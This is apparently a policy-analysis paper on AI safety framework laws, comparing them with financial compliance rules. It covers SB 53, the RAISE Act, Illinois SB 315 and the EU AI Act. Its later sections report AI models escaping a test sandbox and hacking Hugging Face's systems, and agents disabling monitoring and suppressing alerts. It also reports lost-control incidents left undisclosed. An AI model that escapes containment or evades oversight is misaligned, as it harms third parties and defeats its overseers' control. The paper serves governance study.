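Other researchers reply that programs vary and that it is more useful to ask why some work. Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about their compliance with competition and consumer protection law. In a 2009 article, they reported that formal compliance systems made some difference to how firms managed compliance, but that managers' commitment and resources also mattered. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash later reviewed research on compliance systems in several fields, including environmental protection and workplace safety, and found evidence of modest benefits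 that depended heavily on how seriously managers took the system. On this view, outside pressure helps because it gives managers a reason to take the system seriously.

This reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The Australian survey relied on businesses' own reports, and committed managers may also give more flattering accounts. Commitment is also hard to require by law, much harder than a budget, a reporting line or a test. Langevoort (2016) argues that corporate cultures are hard to change with simple remedies such as ethical speeches from the top, and that government enforcers have limited capacity to change how firms run themselves.

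### What the evidence supports

The best-supported finding is that a firm's own measurements become less reliable when an unfavorable result costs it money. The three main studies of bank models used different data and covered both loans and trading, and in each the bias was greater where banks had more to gain. Supervisors had approved the German models in advance, so approval alone did not prevent the bias.

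The evidence that regulatory oversight improves conduct is moderately strong. Misreporting fell when hedge funds had to register, and client complaints rose when midsize advisers left SEC supervision. But in both cases several duties changed at once, and disclosure may explain much of the improvement at hedge funds.

Only one of these studies isolates the effect of requiring internal controls, and it found fewer complaints at the affected brokers. This finding supports a mandate that specifies what the controls must achieve and makes managers vouch for them. A general duty to write suitable policies might not have the same effect.

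The evidence on general duties such as Rule 206(4)-7 is too weak to show whether the compliance program itself changes conduct. It establishes neither the SEC's 2003 claim that such programs work nor the claim that they are mostly cosmetic. A regulator could learn more by applying a new mandate to similar firms in stages and comparing the firms already covered with those still waiting. This is feasible with thousands of investment advisers, but ten AI developers are too few for such a comparison.

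## What AI developers must now write, follow and review

On September 29, 2025, California enacted SB 53 and became the first US state to require AI developers to write safety frameworks and follow them. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws that copy much of its text, and the European Union covers the same companies with its AI Act and a code of practice. Like the financial mandates, all of these require companies to write a program, carry it out and review it regularly. The three state laws have no equivalent of "reasonably designed", the test that lets a financial regulator penalize a firm for a bad program.

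### Whom SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must have a safety framework.

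Under SB 53, a developer's framework only has to cover its models above the computing threshold, so a small but capable model such as o1-mini could fall outside it. The law therefore goes only partway toward the company-level regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Fraud that cost 10,000 people $200,000 each in separate incidents would not count, even though the losses would total $2 billion.

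### The framework and the duty to follow it

Suppose a developer fears that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework must describe how it decides what level of capability would be dangerous, how it tests for that level, and which safeguards it applies in response. It must describe how the developer reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses third parties to check its work. The framework must also cover:

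- the use of national and international standards and industry best practices;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model;
- the response to serious safety incidents;
- internal governance;
- risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model getting around oversight;
- updates to the framework itself.

This list is more specific than Rule 206(4)-7, which left its topics to the SEC's release, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. Before the final votes, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explained that the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could arguably meet the requirement on third-party checks by explaining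 why it does its own testing. SB 53 also does not require a chief compliance officer, although a framework may name one.

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised two weeks of outside testing before each release could apparently drop the promise, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. The law does not require the reasons to be good ones. The publication rule is still stricter than the one for investment advisers, who can weaken their compliance manuals without telling the public.

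When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of any third-party evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It may redact these documents and the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

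### Reports, false statements and whistleblowers

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential and cover a period that public release documents may miss, when only a company's own staff are using a model.

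Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or altering its weights. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception that the developer provoked in a test does not count. A report will be of little help once someone has misused stolen weights, yet developers do not have to report a theft that has not yet injured anyone.

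SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that called its safeguards effective after testing them carefully would have a defense if someone later defeated them, but without those tests it would find it hard to show that the claim was reasonable.

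Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents receive special protection when they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on its investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If one of these employees sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Rule 206(4)-7 has no similar protection for an adviser's chief compliance officer.

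### What California left out

Only the Attorney General can enforce the framework duties, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is therefore at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company in the large category. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the maximum total penalty will depend partly on whether, for example, releasing a model without three promised tests is one violation or three.

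The penalty clause has two other gaps. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces no penalty under it. It also doesn't list a missed annual review as a violation, so the Attorney General would probably have to show that the missed review broke a promise in the developer's framework.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. SB 53 does not create a program of routine examinations like the SEC's, so the state will learn of problems mainly from developers' own reports, whistleblowers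 and the press.

### New York's rulemaking office

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment rewriting it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which gives the amended text, uses California's definitions and ten framework topics, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. A framework that promised only to consult outside experts where appropriate might therefore meet California's requirements but not New York's.

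Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger keeps a developer from delaying its report by postponing its conclusion. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Again, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The act has no whistleblower section.

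New York's main addition is a permanent office to administer the law. It will be part of the Department of Financial Services, the bank regulator that found PricewaterhouseCoopers had weakened a report under pressure from its client. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring more reports, including copies of frameworks. Large developers must pay for the office's work and file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. The penalty is $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

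Over time the office could define what "in detail" requires, much as SEC releases and FINRA rules narrowed firms' discretion. But the act gives it no express power to decide what level of risk is acceptable, and does not provide for examinations of developers.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois requires an annual outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework covers the same ten topics as California's and uses its milder wording. The 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and the maximum penalties match New York's, and the law includes whistleblower protections.

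The audit requirement is stricter than the AML program's independent test in some ways. A bank can use its own employee as the tester, while an AI developer must hire a third party with experience working with experts on frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must let the auditor see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

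The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure requirements, and explains any material deviations. In the report, the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can also ask for access, but the law lets the developer redact the version it shows them, so an auditor may see evidence that the enforcer does not. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the same tension as when banks hire their own testers.

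### Europe's law and its code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity. Its code of practice describes a way to meet these duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that the duties apply to a developer that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model available in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American one.

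Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means, and it can expect more requests for information.

Signatories commit to manage risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which the state laws do not list. They must also set a security goal that specifies which kinds of attackers they will protect their models from. These must include at least insiders and non-government outsiders. A model that tries to copy itself out of the company counts as an insider threat.

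The code sets higher standards than the state laws for the quality of the work. Evaluators need adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, and the code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. The developer should also bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new model, unless it is at least as safe as an earlier one. Risk managers must be independent and have incentives to estimate risk correctly, which were missing at the banks that understated their risks when capital was short.

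Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must report a theft of model weights as a breach even if it has injured nobody.

Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce these duties through the AI Office from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the three state laws gives an agency comparable powers to test a model or stop its release.

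| Regime | Test for the written program | Review | Independent check | Who can read the program | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 206(4)-7 | Reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Advisers Act | Yearly | None required | SEC examiners | SEC |
| AML program rule | Reasonably designed to ensure compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act | Through independent testing | Employees or outsiders who do not run the program | Examiners | FinCEN and bank regulators |
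| California SB 53 | Describes how the developer approaches ten topics | Yearly | None required | Anyone, with redactions | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles the same topics | Yearly | None required | Anyone, with redactions | Attorney General, with a rulemaking office |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audit from 2028 | Describes how the developer approaches the same topics | Yearly | Outside audit every year | Anyone, with redactions | Attorney General |
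| EU AI Act and code | Keeps systemic risk acceptable and security adequate | Yearly | Outside evaluators for most new models | AI Office | European Commission |

### Audits that developers can decline

In September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. These organizations must manage conflicts of interest and may not accept fees that depend on their findings. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney,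 describes the framework as voluntary.

The companion law, AB 1405, does bind auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct an AI audit covered by the law without registering. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while helping to audit it, or conduct an audit if a financial or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but without that rule an auditor can start negotiating for one the day after finishing a favorable report. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's requirements.

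The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary too. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

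The accord would bring auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires them. But a company that hired a weak auditor, or none, would not face the penalties under Illinois law. If it had publicly claimed to have a proper audit, the claim might be deceptive under federal consumer protection law.

### A program without a separate law behind it

The SEC could fault Marathon Asset Management's policy on inside information without alleging an illegal trade, because separate law defines the misconduct the policy had to prevent.

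Suppose an AI developer tests whether its models will help with biological weapons, but only in English. A model that refuses in English might answer freely in another language. If the developer's published framework describes the tests accurately and the developer runs them before every release, it has probably complied with SB 53. An adviser with a similar gap in its manual could have violated Rule 206(4)-7 from the day it adopted the manual.

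Because the state laws mainly require a developer to follow its own framework, they also discourage precise promises. A developer that promises ten days of outside testing but allows only eight has broken its framework and may owe up to $1 million, while a competitor that promises to test "as appropriate" and allows two days may owe nothing. New York's demand for detail reduces the advantage of vague promises, but a developer can still describe a weak test in detail.

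Legislatures have reason not to set a standard for an adequate framework while nobody agrees on one. Publishing the frameworks may partly make up for this, because researchers, customers and rival companies can compare them, which they cannot do with investment advisers' private manuals. A developer with an obviously weak framework may face public pressure to improve it. That pressure depends on outsiders recognizing the weakness in a redacted document, and SB 53 gives them no legal way to force a change.

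Some wording in the state laws comes close to a standard. All three define a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and penalize a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". An attorney general could argue that a document with no real safeguards does not meet this definition. That argument would be much harder to make against a poor framework than against an empty one. Frameworks must also describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", though the developer itself judges whether they are adequate. California's legislative findings mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the operative sections impose no such duty.

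Illinois law goes somewhat further. An auditor who assesses internal controls in detail could criticize the program's design, for example by reporting that the safety team lacks the authority to delay a release. But the statute directs the auditor to assess whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework, and does not require an opinion on whether the tests or danger thresholds are good enough. A critical assessment would not by itself lead to a penalty.

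The EU is the clearest exception. The AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk applies whatever a developer's framework says, so the Commission can object to a framework even if the developer has followed it perfectly. The code still leaves much of the judgment to developers, who write their own criteria for acceptable risk and may proceed only if a model meets them. The AI Office will have to decide whether those criteria are reasonable.

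The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version of the bill that would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards for audits. The advanced standards would have included criteria for whether a system's level of risk was appropriate, given its purpose, its likely misuse and the severity of possible harm. The final law dropped the commission and both kinds of standard, but working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help the agency identify existing standards.

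A standard could still gain legal force through private lawsuits. SB 813 makes an audit performed under a standard identified through the law relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. A jury deciding whether a developer had been careless could then compare the developer's safeguards with a standard other than the developer's own framework.

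## The first year of binding AI safety frameworks

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and made the largest AI developers legally accountable for safety frameworks that many had first written voluntarily. Within eleven months, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, OpenAI's experimental models had broken into another company's systems, and California had sued OpenAI under older laws.

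### What the frameworks promise

Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

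Under these criteria, a company should first state how much risk it will accept, as both a probability and a severity. It should then choose a measurable warning sign, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. It should explain why meeting the standard keeps the risk within the limit, and commit to pausing if it cannot meet the standard. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the study gives a score, the reasons for it and quotations from the framework.

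Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | What it should contain | Median score | Score for matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and how each could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
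| Risk analysis and evaluation | A limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards chosen in advance and checked over time | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no way to measure them. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" a major step such as a pause, or will take it "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. The median company scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. US banks, by contrast, must include both a compliance officer and independent testing in their AML programs.

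METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven address how to test a model without underestimating its abilities.

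The two comparisons are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework contained an element, while Stelling and colleagues scored how fully it did. METR counts a company's stated intention to explore outside oversight as an accountability element, but the same statement would earn few points from SaferAI.

Low scores do not prove that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed written commitments, which may not match what a company does, and that the scoring involved judgment. The ideal framework they used comes from a proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and it applies the standards of industries with decades of practice to a young one. That last objection does not apply to the 54 percent figure, which includes only commitments that at least one AI company has already made.

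### How the promises changed

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. When a company does not publish a list of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the changes reflect new knowledge or lower standards.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities the framework tracks, and said it would handle that risk through its usage policies and rules for model behavior. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with those conditions, such a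 clause lets one company's lower standard spread to others. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about several frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

Anthropic narrowed its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, days before it first released a model under its stricter "ASL-3" protections, so that security at that level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Version 3 of the policy, released in February 2026, made a much larger change. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached a danger threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and it no longer included an unconditional promise to pause alone.

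Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company probably could not reach the highest levels of security without government help. In return, it promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to have outsiders review the reports in some circumstances.

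The argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by one company may only change who builds the next model. But the original promise was meant to withstand competitive pressure. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because a developer may drop any promise as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

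### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the framework required safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore violated SB 53.

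OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the report. It also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

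The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure the new model lacked that ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

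If the framework required the safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, OpenAI probably broke it. The company could have amended the framework and published its reasons, but a sentence in a report about one model is not obviously an amendment. If OpenAI's reading was correct and it judged the model's autonomy in good faith, it probably complied. Either way, the legal dispute is about what OpenAI had promised. A financial regulator applying the "reasonably designed" standard could also have asked whether a model this good at hacking needed the safeguards, whether or not the framework required them.

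The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. Other developers therefore got no guidance on how the state would interpret an ambiguous promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

### An incident outside the reporting rules

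In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, with their usual safety filters turned off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later said the models had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

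Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It described the attack publicly on July 16, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of the models until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. The incident injured nobody and caused no catastrophic harm, and KQED concluded that OpenAI's test fell under the law's exclusion for deception that a developer provokes in a test. The state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply because OpenAI meant to provoke hacking inside the test environment, not an escape from it. But the state would also have had to show that any deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

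Since OpenAI had no duty to report the incident, the state could not penalize it for not reporting it. The escape did not in itself violate SB 53 either. To use that law, the state would have had to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework or made a misleading statement covered by the statute. Even if the law had required a report, OpenAI would have sent it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

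State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that his work was not done. On August 24, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state to toughen the law, which the company had once opposed. The request is evidence in OpenAI's favor, though the company also had a commercial reason to make it. As of KQED's July account, only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers had publicly disclosed a model escaping containment, and a stricter reporting rule would apply to their competitors too.

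### California's suit against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states also demanded answers. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group.

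The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second concerns public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, the state could in principle use it to argue that OpenAI had also violated SB 53.

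The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, Xinhua reports. At that rate, 400 violations would add up to the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so the court order may matter more to OpenAI than the fines. The older laws also do not require the state to connect the incident to 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

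Much of the complaint concerns differences between what OpenAI said and what it did. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. He also alleges that OpenAI didn't follow its own internal policies. If he can prove these claims, OpenAI's failure would be one of execution, made worse by ignored warnings, as at TD Bank.

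According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company instead handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California has no examination program like the SEC's, so it began with a subpoena after the harm had occurred and sued less than seven weeks later.

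Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognizing when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and would continue to do so.

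The claim that the problem is common has some support. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents involving both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But even if every developer has lost control of its agents, that does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

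Bonta also relies on facts that OpenAI chose to publish. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A developer that looks for failures and publishes them may therefore create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Bank regulators keep examination findings confidential partly to avoid this problem.

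METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

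Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy in February 2026. In one section, it argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that this argument left out the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. METR based the review on changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the report, and said it would review the report again if the published version differed in ways that mattered (METR, 2026).

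In the next report, published on August 14, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR had access to a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a total above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one of the indicators that Anthropic tracks.

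METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. A factor of 1.97 is below two, so the public wording could be literally accurate and still mislead readers. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

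On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based that conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic could therefore accept that the threshold applied without conceding that its August report was wrong.

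Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because they have not seen most of the evidence. For a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redacted material was confidential and could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to build AI faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know what kind of information is missing.

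### Pauses and voluntary disclosures

Developers have also held back models and revealed problems when no framework law appears to have required it. KQED reports that a day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model after that model escaped its test environment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted this.

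Anthropic's August risk report also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not covered some conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. The filters did not run on a large channel, much as TD Bank's software did not screen most of its payments. But Anthropic published its gap, whereas TD's executives knew about theirs for months without telling regulators.

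The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first skeptical of the reports but came to value them because Anthropic was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. He found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming the company was not leaving out the worst. Readers cannot check that assumption for Anthropic, but if California's figures are right, OpenAI had published only about a third of the incidents it later acknowledged to the state.

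## What the financial record predicts for AI safety frameworks

Eleven months is too short to judge the AI laws by their results, but decades of experience with financial compliance programs support five predictions about how developers and regulators will behave. Any of them could be wrong, and events over the next two or three years could show which are.

### Developers will make vaguer commitments

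If the law punishes developers only for violating their own safety frameworks, they have reason to write frameworks that are hard to violate. The evidence from finance for this prediction is indirect. Brokers' chief executives would rather certify that they have processes than that their controls work, because the first statement is harder to disprove. But a financial firm can violate the "reasonably designed" standard just by having a vague compliance manual, so such firms gain less from vagueness than AI developers do under SB 53.

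*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework defined a threshold as accelerating AI research substantially, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version referred only to "historical rates".

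The timing does not fit the prediction well. Weakened or removed commitments made up 78 percent of the changes in revisions before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent afterwards. Developers were already loosening their commitments before anyone could fine them for breaking one. They also added 173 new commitments across the revisions. Zhu warns that there are too few revisions to show what the law caused, and that no other person coded the changes independently, although language models repeated the coding as a check.

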